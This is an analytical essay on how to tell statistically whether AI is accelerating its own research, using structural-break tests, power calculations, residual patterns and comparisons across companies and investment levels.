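When the delay before release shrinks, the trend looks steeper. If OpenAI's internal testing shrank from six months for GPT-4 to three weeks for GPT-5, the public saw about 34 months of progress in the 29 months between the two releases. That would have made the trend look about 18% steeper with no change in the pace of research. The 18% is an upper limit because GPT-5's testing took at least three weeks. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the gap between their internal and public models as a sign of how fast capabilities are advancing. Outsiders could use the same figures to correct a trend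 for changes in the delay.

Access to a company's internal data removes much of the wait. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026, about eight months after staff got Mythos Preview. If that model had suddenly raised uplift, internal data would by then have shown 60% of the change in slope and public data 20%, assuming the delays in the example. But some internal evidence never becomes public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

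### When AI's help could first have mattered

Anthropic's records of its own code give the best published indication of when large gains became possible. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen eightfold, which is three doublings, or about one every five months since Claude Code appeared. Anthropic's article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place, but its detailed account uses 2024.

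Anthropic puts Claude's share of the merged code at more than 80% and considers that figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code generated by other software. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

The eightfold rise overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges. It doesn't account for quality, and people write more code that they would otherwise have done without when writing it takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years and that probably nobody would have started. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million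 a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the average weekly rate in 2025, but software has plainly not become 14 times as good. People disagree about how much research the extra code represents, even within METR, where some of Kwa's colleagues reject his estimate.

The flat part of the series, though, is more useful than the rise for dating the effect. Four flat years do not prove that AI was no help, because engineers could have put the time they saved into better code or more careful thought. But if chatbots had made them much more productive in 2023 or 2024, the amount of code they merged would very likely have gone up.

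Claude Code came out in February 2025, so that is a reasonable earliest date for coding agents to have mattered. Their help with harder work probably came later. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeed without the user having to make corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026.

### The timing test

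These dates can rule out AI as the cause of some bends. If a trend bent before capable AI assistance existed, and the gap is larger than the measurement error in the dates, that assistance did not cause the bend.

The test can be stricter, because even the fastest improvement takes time to reach the data. With the delays in the example, coding agents that began to help in February 2025 would first have affected a company's internal models in May and public scores in August. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a similar one in METR's time horizons to October 2024, which is 16 and 10 months too early for those agents to have caused them. The stricter test matters for the October date because it is only four months before Claude Code's release, and a fitted break could easily be wrong by that much.

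Such a result rules out a contribution from coding agents, but not from other uses of AI. A count of merged code would miss most of the work language models do filtering training data and grading answers. Anyone applying the test has to specify which kind of help they mean and when it became good enough to matter.

The test also guards against crediting a model with its own jump in capability. A model's score reflects the tools its makers had while building it, so the model's own help can show up only in its successors. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method for measuring acceleration, lists this among the method's limitations. Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's earlier trend, but it cannot have caused that jump itself. The best candidate for an earlier model that did is Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest in November 2025, but staff were using an early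 Mythos Preview about three months later. With the delays in the example, only the quickest fifth of Opus 4.5's contribution would have arrived by then. The timing therefore fits Anthropic's judgement that the jump came from something other than AI-accelerated research. Mythos Preview's own contribution would have begun to reach internal models in late May 2026 and public data in late August.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Any bend in public data after August 2025 is late enough for coding agents to have caused it, but by then companies were also spending far more on compute and still expanding reinforcement learning, and either of these could also have caused it.

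## Telling a bend from noise

The timing test is useful only after someone has established that a trend bent. Scores scatter around any line, and a line with a bend always fits them at least as well as a straight one, because its two parts can have the same slope. A better fit is therefore evidence of a bend only if the improvement is larger than scatter alone would usually produce.

### One line or two

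Suppose a company releases a model every quarter for three years. The first eight score 101, 102, 109, 110, 117, 117, 123 and 125 on a capability index, and the last four score 135, 140, 151 and 155. A straight line fitted to all twelve scores rises by 19.7 points a year, and its squared residuals sum to 139.3. Separate lines for the first eight and the last four rise by 14.5 and 28.4 points a year, so the second slope is 1.96 times the first. The squared residuals from these two lines sum to 24.6.

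In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a way to compare two such sums. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, in *strucchange*, a guide to software for break tests, give the formula, which comes to this once divided by the number of parameters:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum for one line, S₂ is the sum for two, n is the number of models, and k is the number of parameters in each line, here a level and a slope. The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the second is the scatter that remains. In the example, F is 18.7. If the trend had not changed and the residuals were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time, so scatter is a poor explanation for the bend.

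The two lines don't have to meet at the break, so F also rises when scores jump to a new level and then continue at the old slope. An analyst who cares only about the slope can require the lines to meet there.

### Searching for the date

Chow's threshold is correct only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the scores, but people usually test the date where a chart seems to bend. To correct for this, they can compute F for every plausible date, take the largest value, and compare it with a stricter threshold, because the largest of many values is often high by chance.

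The example has five possible dates for a bend that leave at least four models on each side. Testing each at the 1% level keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5% and raises the threshold from 4.46 to 8.65, which the example still passes. For long series, analysts use a table of thresholds that Donald Andrews published in 1993 and corrected in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). When one parameter may change, the 1% threshold is 6.6 for a date chosen in advance and 12.2 for a search over the middle 70% of the series, the range Hansen (2012) recommends in *Structural Breaks*.

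Those thresholds are too lenient for short series. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. According to the standard table, noise alone would produce a result that large only 0.8% of the time. When Hansen simulated series of the same length with no break, noise produced one 10.6% of the time.

*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) shows how easily conventional methods can find a break in a series that has none. Other economists had argued that the trend in US output broke at some point after the war, perhaps with the oil shock of the early 1970s. In the 158 quarters of data, the F statistic had five separate peaks above the textbook threshold of 3.1. Christiano then generated 1,000 artificial series with no break, and found that an economist following conventional practice could find one in almost all of them. The correct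 threshold was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the series chosen without looking at the data, and 10.2 for the largest F in each series. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and about 40% of the artificial series had a larger one.

The strictest threshold will miss some real breaks. The right threshold depends on how people picked the date, and Christiano points out that they can rarely say exactly how they picked it.

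A trend may also break more than once. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to cover this. A temporary spurt in AI growth, for example, would have two breaks, at its start and end. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that a test for a single break can easily miss this pattern. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a maximum, such as five.

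The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a way to choose the number of breaks without a significance threshold. It equals n × ln(S ÷ n) plus ln(n) for every parameter, and the description with the lowest total is chosen. In the example, a break adds three parameters: a level, a slope and a date. The better fit lowers the first term by 20.8 and the parameters add 7.5, so the description with the break has the lower BIC. But BIC can miss real breaks. Zeileis's *Testing, Monitoring, and Dating Structural Changes in the UK Seatbelt Data* analysed monthly deaths and serious injuries among British car drivers from 1969 to 1984. The search over dates gave strong evidence of a break, and the best pair of dates matched the 1973 oil crisis and the 1983 seat belt law, yet BIC was lowest with no break.

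Dating a break is harder than detecting one. Hansen's best estimate for when US growth changed was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. The timing test therefore requires a confidence interval as well as a date.

### Testing as new models arrive

Running a separate 5% test for acceleration on each new model does not work, because the false alarms accumulate. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test instead keeps a running total of the residuals from the old trend. While the trend holds, positive and negative residuals roughly cancel. If models keep beating the trend, the total drifts until it crosses a boundary that it would cross only 5% of the time if the trend had not changed.

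In the example, the last four models lie 5.7, 7.1, 14.5 and 14.9 points above the line fitted to the first eight and extended forward. These residuals add up to about 42 points, whereas scatter alone would typically leave a total within about 7 points of zero. Most of that 7-point margin comes from uncertainty about where the old line would have gone.

Zeileis ran a related monitoring test on the driver data, using the seven years before the seat belt law as the stable period. It signalled a change in August 1983, about seven months after the law took effect. Such monitoring needs a stable period, which is a problem if AI's contribution was already growing. In a CUSUM test, a jump in level moves the total just as a steeper slope does. Casini and Perron report that tests which do not model the break explicitly can become less likely to detect it as it gets bigger, because a large break inflates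 the estimate of the scatter.

Recent breaks are the hardest to find. The standard search covers only the middle 70% of a series, so for one that runs from January 2023 to early December 2026, it cannot find a break after about May 2026. Under the delays assumed earlier, Claude Mythos Preview's contribution to research would have begun to affect public scores in late August, so the search could not find it yet.

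Hansen describes an alternative that compares the residuals of the last few models with those of every earlier run of the same length. With 20 earlier models and a recent run of four, there are 17 earlier runs, so even a recent run more extreme than all of them would occur by chance about one time in 18.

### How long a bend takes to show

Power is the probability that a test detects a change that is really there. It depends mainly on the standard error of the new slope, which is the typical error in estimating it:

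standard error = σ ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical size of a residual, t is a model's date in years, and t̄ is the average date. Suppose the old slope was exactly 15 points a year and σ is 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress. This slope is realistic. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate 16.4 points a year for Anthropic's models between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the company's own version of the ECI.

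Four evenly spaced models over half a year lie 0.25 and 0.083 years on either side of their average date. The squares of the four distances add up to 0.139, whose square root is 0.373, and dividing 2 points by 0.373 years gives 5.4 points a year. The table repeats the calculation for longer periods and gives the power of a two-sided 5% test.

| Models after the break | Period | Standard error, points a year | Power if the slope doubles to 30 | Power if it rises 1.2-fold to 18 |
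|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 | 80% | 9% |
| 8 | 1 year | 2.2 | Over 99% | 28% |
| 16 | 2 years | 0.8 | Over 99% | 96% |

A doubling is therefore detectable within months, while a 20% rise takes about 20 months to detect with 80% power. In the growth model, labour uplift that doubled every year steepened the trend by less than 20%. Even with clean data, AI could provide that much uplift for a year and a half before a test was likely to detect it.

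Most of the assumptions behind the table make a change look easier to detect than it would be. The table assumes that the old slope is known exactly. If the slope is instead estimated from 12 models over two years, the power to detect a 1.2-fold rise after two years falls from 96% to 69%. The table also assumes that σ is known exactly. An analyst who had to estimate it from the four new models alone would need a change of 4.3 standard errors, not 1.96, and a doubling produces a change of only 2.8 standard errors after six months. Finally, the table assumes that the break date is known and that the change takes full effect at once. With the delays in the earlier example, a sudden rise in uplift took nine months to show up fully in the public data.

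The most important assumption is that the residuals are independent. Successive models share code, data and often a common base, so if one is above the trend, the next probably will be too. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error after two years is 1.5 times as large, and the power to detect the 1.2-fold rise again falls to about 69%. An analyst who ignored the correlation would get false alarms 19% of the time instead of 5%.

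Detection could take even longer, because a lucky discovery may stay in every later model and keep the series from returning to its old line. In the extreme case, each release adds a permanent random shock of 2 points. With eight releases a year, it then takes about 13 months to reach 80% power to detect a doubling, and 28 years for a 1.2-fold rise. Real series are probably somewhere between the two cases. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that remain valid in both.

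The table is too pessimistic because its formula leaves out where the new line starts. If the trend bent without a jump, and the analyst knows where the old line ended, starting the new line at that point cuts the standard error by almost half. But the estimate would then count any jump in level as a steeper slope.

### Why real series do worse

Eight useful models a year is a lot for one company. Most analyses keep only models that set a new record. If a company produces four of those a year, the standard error is 2.7 points after one year and 1.1 points after two.

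Keeping only records also favours lucky scores. If four models are equally good and each score has 2 points of noise, the best score will be 2.1 points too high on average, and with eight models it will be 2.8 points too high. The record therefore rises as more models compete, though each doubling in the number of models adds less than three weeks' worth of progress.

The pace of releases has a larger effect. Many charts carry the latest record forward until a new one replaces it. If a company goes from releasing every six months to every two, the average age of its latest model falls from three months to one. On a chart rising 15 points a year, that adds 2.5 points. If the change happens over one year, the slope looks 17% steeper that year even if research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces this problem by interpolating between records, and repeats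 its analysis using only the main numbered releases.

Saturation, where models approach the top of a test, can hide a real bend. The statistical model behind the ECI relates capability to benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve, so an error of one percentage point shifts estimated capability about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%. METR's time horizon has a similar problem, which is why METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

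Adding harder benchmarks postpones saturation but also changes the measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) recalculated the trend 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI. The median slope was 0.54 units a year on the paper's scale, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The top of that range is nearly 20% above the median, so replacing some benchmarks partway through a series could produce a bend as large as the 1.2-fold rise in the table. New benchmarks are also hardest to calibrate when few models do well on them, which adds uncertainty at the frontier, where a recent bend would appear. Changes in the tools or computing power that models may use during a test can have a similar effect.

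Ho and colleagues tested a break detector on artificial data, typically with 600 models over ten years. They fitted a two-piece line to the frontier models, let the software choose the date of the break, and declared an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, they detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise eightfold made detection about four times slower.

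That is faster than the power table suggests, but the detector was also much more prone to false alarms. On artificial series with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, an alarm should raise that to only about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

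A failure to detect a bend can be just as uninformative. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A straight line may have fitted best only because the earlier data were too few to establish a slope.

### What the residuals look like

Residuals can help show what kind of change took place, provided the analyst measures them from the old trend extended forward. Fitting one line to all the data distorts the residuals, because the new models pull the line upwards. In the twelve-model example, the residuals from the single line are positive at the start, mostly negative in the middle and positive again at the end.

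The table gives the residuals that four different events would produce, without noise, if the old slope was 15 points a year.

| Quarters after the change | One unusually good score | Sudden jump in level | One-off gain that arrives over six months | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

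A single outlier is most likely a lucky score, a measurement error or an unusually large training run. A lasting jump in level points to a one-off change of method. Self-acceleration would produce a run of growing positive residuals. If the residuals grow by more each time, the slope is still rising.

A one-time gain that arrives over six months looks identical to a doubled slope for the first two quarters. In the third quarter they differ by less than 4 points, or about twice the typical noise, so an analyst would want at least a fourth quarter of data before deciding which one occurred. The gains from reinforcement learning may have taken a year or two to arrive, and distinguishing such a slow gain from a doubled slope would take correspondingly longer. Rising investment can also produce the same growing residuals.

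If the residuals get larger in both directions, models have become more varied or the test has become noisier, and the slope may not have changed. Casini and Perron note that a break test can give badly misleading results if the analyst ignores this change in spread.

### Which curve the trend follows

Even when a trend has clearly steepened, a short series is little evidence of where it is heading. The next table compares four curves that have the same values at the start, after one year and after two years. One is a pair of straight lines with a bend at one year. In the quadratic curve, the slope rises by the same amount each year, and in the exponential curve, it rises by the same percentage. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, here in year 7. Since a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in effective compute, the three smooth curves all represent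 faster-than-exponential growth.

| Years | Two straight lines | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 1.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 71 | 79 | 82 | 84 |
| 4 | 98 | 120 | 133 | 150 |
| 6 | 150 | 225 | 306 | 675 |

During the first two years, the three smooth curves are never more than 0.3 points apart. Over a short stretch, a level, a slope and a constant curvature describe almost any smooth curve closely, and these three curves differ only in the smaller terms that become important later. With 2 points of noise, telling the quadratic from the hyperbolic would take thousands of models in those two years, even though the hyperbolic forecast is three times as high as the quadratic by year 6.

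Epoch AI had the same difficulty with real data because several faster-than-linear curves fitted about equally well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons and predicts a near-term plateau, while METR's exponential curve keeps rising through the same period. Reporting a slope ratio over a stated period is therefore much safer than forecasting runaway growth or a plateau.

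### Fixing the test in advance

Many false alarms come from choices people make after seeing the data. Pre-registration, which means publishing the full plan of a test before the data arrive, removes those choices.

Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed rule for AI companies that triggers an alarm if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline trend, over at least three months. They argue that the baseline has to come from a fixed period because a moving one can hide a steady acceleration. If progress speeds up by 20% every year, it is always 1.2 times as fast as the year before, but after five years it is 2.5 times as fast as it was at the start.

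The rule uses only two scores for the recent slope, so the result depends heavily on which two. Anterola and colleagues read a score of 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. Progress since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier, was 2.66 times the baseline. Progress since Opus 4.6, which scored 152 and came out 61 days earlier, was 3.29 times the baseline. The three-month minimum rules out Opus 4.6. The longer interval also reduces the effect of noise. With 2 points of noise in each score, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.5 for the longer interval and 1.0 for the shorter one, even if the baseline is exactly right.

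A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real accelerations. With the same noise and a three-month interval, a rule that requires the trend to look five times as steep would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss nearly every true doubling. A twofold threshold would detect a true doubling only about half the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 7% of checks when the trend was unchanged. Using more models and a longer period would reduce both errors but delay the result.

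A plan for detecting self-acceleration would have to specify:

- the version of the index, including its benchmarks, the tools and computing power that models may use, and what happens when a benchmark saturates;
- which models count, and whether their dates are those of internal use or public release (Anterola and colleagues prefer internal dates, partly because a company could delay a release to stay under a threshold);
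- the baseline period, and the range of dates in which a break would be early or late enough to fit the suspected cause;
- the test statistic and its threshold, which the analyst should find by simulating unbroken series with realistic correlations and release dates;
- when the checks take place, and how long a steeper slope has to last;
- the power to detect slope ratios of, say, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

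Without the last item, nobody could interpret a negative result. Eight models in a year with no detectable bend would be good evidence against a doubling but almost no evidence against a 1.2-fold rise.

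## Comparing trends to separate AI's effect from rising investment

Even when a trend passes every statistical test for a bend, higher spending alone may have caused it. This explanation is hard to rule out because spending pays for larger training runs, more researchers and more experiments at the same time. With a bigger budget, a company's models, algorithms and code output would all improve faster even if its researchers never used AI tools.

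Correlations between trends are weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If two quantities grow exponentially at steady rates, their logarithms rise in straight lines and are perfectly correlated, whatever caused the growth. Comparing growth rates year by year removes the shared trend, but a rise in spending pushes up several growth rates together. Higher capability can also cause more AI use, because researchers use better models more. AI use in research would therefore rise with capability even if it did nothing to speed up research.

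Rising investment can also distort measures of algorithmic efficiency, even though these are meant to exclude the effect of training compute, because some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that only bought more chips could therefore seem to have improved its algorithms fourfold.

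An experiment would isolate AI's effect more cleanly, but experiments are getting harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025, and it began a larger study that August. METR (2026) now considers the new results unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI probably have the most reason to decline, so the study is likely to understate the gain. A leading AI company is even less likely to give up AI for a year, so we have to compare trends instead.

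### Progress per unit of input

The most direct check is to predict a company's progress from its staff and compute, then see whether its actual progress was faster. In the invented example below, two companies start with the growth rates used earlier, and both then speed up by the same amount. The first speeds up because it spends more, and the second because AI makes its researchers more productive while its spending stays on the old trend.

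| Growth in one year | Either company before | Company that spends more | Company that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Experiment compute | 3-fold | 4.9-fold | 3-fold |
| Training compute, in doublings | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, in doublings | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| **Effective compute, in doublings** | **4.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| Algorithmic efficiency predicted from inputs | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
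| **Input-adjusted residual** | **0** | **0** | **+1.0** |

The slope ratio is 1.25 at both companies, and only the residual differs. The predictions come from the growth equation with labour uplift held at 1. For the company that spends more, they assume a 25% increase in staff and experiment compute on the first day, with the rest added steadily over the year. At the other company, uplift has to jump to 2.25 immediately and reach about 5.5 by the end of the year.

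The residual of one doubling shows that something besides the measured inputs changed, but it doesn't show that AI caused it. The second company's column would look the same if its researchers had discovered a better training method without AI's help. The move to reinforcement learning is a realistic example. While such a change is still producing gains, the test can't distinguish its effect from AI's.

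The residual can also include the effect of investment if the analyst misses some inputs. Suppose the analyst knows how many researchers the first company hired but assumes that its experiment compute stayed on the old trend. The equation then predicts 2.2 doublings instead of 2.5, leaving a residual of 0.3 that AI did not cause. Paying more for better researchers or for training data would have a similar effect, since neither adds to headcount or compute.

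### Which series moves first

If rising investment is making capabilities improve faster, spending should rise first, then staff and compute, then capability. If AI is causing the speedup, its use in research should rise first, then algorithmic efficiency, then capability, and spending need not change.

The timing test has ruled out coding agents as the cause of the ECI's acceleration in 2024. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, popst, estimates from anecdotes that coding models first gave real help at least 18 months after that acceleration.

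The order of events cannot so easily show that AI was the cause. If public benchmark scores started rising faster soon after the rise in Anthropic's merged code, that would fit AI speeding up its own development, but a shared cause would produce the same order. Reinforcement learning is one such cause, because it made models better at both benchmarks and writing code. Staff use a new model before outsiders can score it, so merged code would rise before public scores even if the extra code contributed nothing to research.

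Dating each model's scores from when staff first used it would remove this false lead. Spending is harder to correct for. Companies order chips well in advance, partly because they expect AI to make good use of them, so spending can rise first even when AI later accounts for much of the progress.

### Companies with better internal models

Investment and new methods tend to affect the whole industry, while each company's best unreleased model is available only to its own staff. If AI is speeding up research, the company with the best internal model should speed up most. Suppose its effective compute used to double 4 times a year and now doubles 6 times, while its rivals went from 4 to 5. Common causes would explain the one extra doubling that every company gained, and the leader's better model would explain its second. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only if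 nothing else changed at the leader at the same time.

However, new methods don't reach every company at the same time. The writer nostalgebraist makes this argument about METR's findings in a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When the ECI data are split by company, the 2024 acceleration appears at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, whose trend steepened in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after. The later change may therefore be the gain from large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI got in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. The data are sparse and noisy, and two changes of similar size need not have the same cause. Still, the argument is a serious problem for any comparison that credits a company's late acceleration to help from its own models.

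Revenue is another confounder, because a company with a better model can also earn more money to invest. According to Todd's figures from spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so some of its faster progress could have been catching up.

Comparing companies can also miss a real effect because they sell their coding agents, so a rival's engineers may be using the leader's tools. The result also depends on which models are compared. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. This test would work best with a strong model that its developer kept private for many months while no company was changing its methods.

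### Research that AI can and cannot do

AI helps with some kinds of research more than others. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that paradigm shifts such as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, the kind of work Claude handles well. It is still unclear whether current training methods can give models good judgement about which research to pursue. If AI is causing faster progress, kernels, simulated practice tasks and experiments with a clear score should improve faster than before, while new paradigms should arrive at about the old rate. A general rise in spending should speed up both.

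Unfortunately, research with a clear score is also easier to speed up with money. A company with twice the experiment compute can try twice as many variations on a method and keep the best, but the extra compute may do little for someone who lacks a good idea. Investment could therefore speed up the same kinds of research as AI does. The comparison also needs a rate of progress for research that AI can't do, but paradigm shifts happen only every few years, which is far too rare for anyone to notice a 50% change in their frequency.

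AI may also speed up research it cannot do itself, because researchers have more time for ideas if agents take over the coding. The gap between the two kinds of research would then understate AI's effect. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers divide their time, which would show whether they had shifted from coding to ideas. They also propose comparing productivity gains between teams, such as those working on safety and on the main phase of training. This comparison would be more informative if the teams had similar budget growth and equally measurable results, but safety work is usually harder to measure.

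### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

Economists have faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that information technology was about to cause explosive economic growth, defined as more than 20% a year. If computers cannot replace workers and materials, those scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

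The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of total spending. In one simulation, where the elasticity between labour and information capital was 1.25 and information capital improved by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Nordhaus derived several signatures from this model and compared them with US data series, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

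| Signature of approaching explosive growth | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
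| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Even the two positive results put explosive growth about a century away. In the simulation, growth took off when capital's share of income reached 80%, which would happen in about 2100 if the share kept rising at its recent pace. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. They also tend to give too late a date for a process that speeds up, because they assume a straight line.

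Nordhaus also admits that rising productivity growth, the most important prediction, "does not provide a strong differential diagnosis" because it could have other causes. A steeper AI trend is ambiguous in the same way. The other predictions are more useful because they concern the mechanism behind the growth. The matching questions for AI research are whether cheap AI labour can replace human researchers and whether more labour of either kind can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

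One of the figures Chan and colleagues want tracked is the share of a company's research spending that goes on compute, which is closely related to capital's share of income. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing people, but it could equally mean that investors have paid for more chips. Separating the compute that runs AI systems doing research from the compute that runs experiments would help, because ordinary investment gives a company no particular reason to favour the first. Headcount is a less reliable sign because it also depends on funding and the job market. People may also become more valuable while AI still needs their direction, so a company could keep hiring until automation was almost complete.

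Nordhaus's negative results are weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. As Overcoming Bias's *Failed Singularity Model* notes, growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from capital replacing labour in production, and the model has no feedback from computers to research. AI could also speed up research inside a few companies for years before it visibly affected national productivity.

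### When AI revenue pays for chips

AI revenue pays for more chips, which can make a trend much steeper even if AI does none of the research. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. On a logarithmic plot, the slope in early 2026 is about 1.8 times the slope in 2024. If growth in training compute had sped up by the same ratio, from 2 doublings a year to 3.6, the slope of effective compute would have risen by 40% with no change in software progress. The real effect is smaller because the supply of chips is limited, so some of the extra money only raises the price of renting them.

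Reinvesting revenue from AI in its development counts as self-acceleration only if AI also does some of the development work. If customers kept paying for a company's models but its researchers and chip designers stopped using AI, any slowdown in progress would measure what AI had been contributing. The remaining progress would come from ordinary reinvestment, since the same money from advertising or oil would have bought the same chips.

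If AI helps design a chip that does more computing per dollar, the improvement counts as self-acceleration no matter who pays for the chip. If a company spends its revenue on chips that run research agents, the gain counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the same money would have achieved if spent on human researchers or more experiments, whichever would have helped more.

If AI discovers an algorithm that improves a model, the better model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. AI's research caused some of that extra growth, so strictly it counts as self-acceleration, but tracing a chip purchase back to one algorithm through a company's accounts isn't feasible in practice. It is simpler to count all purchased compute as investment and accept that the estimate of AI's effect will be somewhat too low. A similar choice arises when a company buys more compute for experiments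 because AI has given its researchers more to test. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share at Anthropic depends on that choice.

### Why new data may not settle the argument

Better data may still leave the experts divided. Toner and colleagues reached this conclusion from their workshop in July 2025, where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. The participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

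- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, raising productivity by perhaps 20% at first and eventually 1,000-fold.
- **Fizzle:** automation spreads in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to keep capabilities growing.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it cannot do limit the pace of the whole. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
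- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Sceptics and people who expect fast progress can each explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were the easy ones and that faster progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

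A positive input-adjusted residual can fit opposite views of how much AI will eventually speed up progress. If AI does 75% of a researcher's work instantly, the remaining 25% limits labour uplift to a factor of 4, which is enough to double the speed of software progress. The residual would then be positive, but someone who believes in Amdahl's law could see the doubling as the most that AI will ever deliver, while someone who expects an explosion would see it as an early step.

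The four comparisons can therefore narrow the disagreement but not end it. Input-adjusted progress, the order of events and differences between companies are all evidence about whether AI has already sped up research, and people on every side could in principle accept that it has. These comparisons are much weaker evidence about whether the speed-up will continue. A longer series of residuals would help a little, because the effect of an uplift that stopped at 4 would fade. But people who expect an explosion could interpret that slowdown as a pause before the next bottleneck is removed.

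Comparing kinds of research bears more directly on the dispute over whether some tasks will keep resisting automation. Under Amdahl's law, the same tasks should resist it year after year. In an explosion, fewer and fewer tasks should resist it, until almost none do. In the expanding-pie model, new hard-to-automate tasks should keep replacing those that AI takes over. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking whether researchers keep having to take on such new tasks. Even this evidence would come late, since the hardest tasks might not be automated until shortly before full automation.

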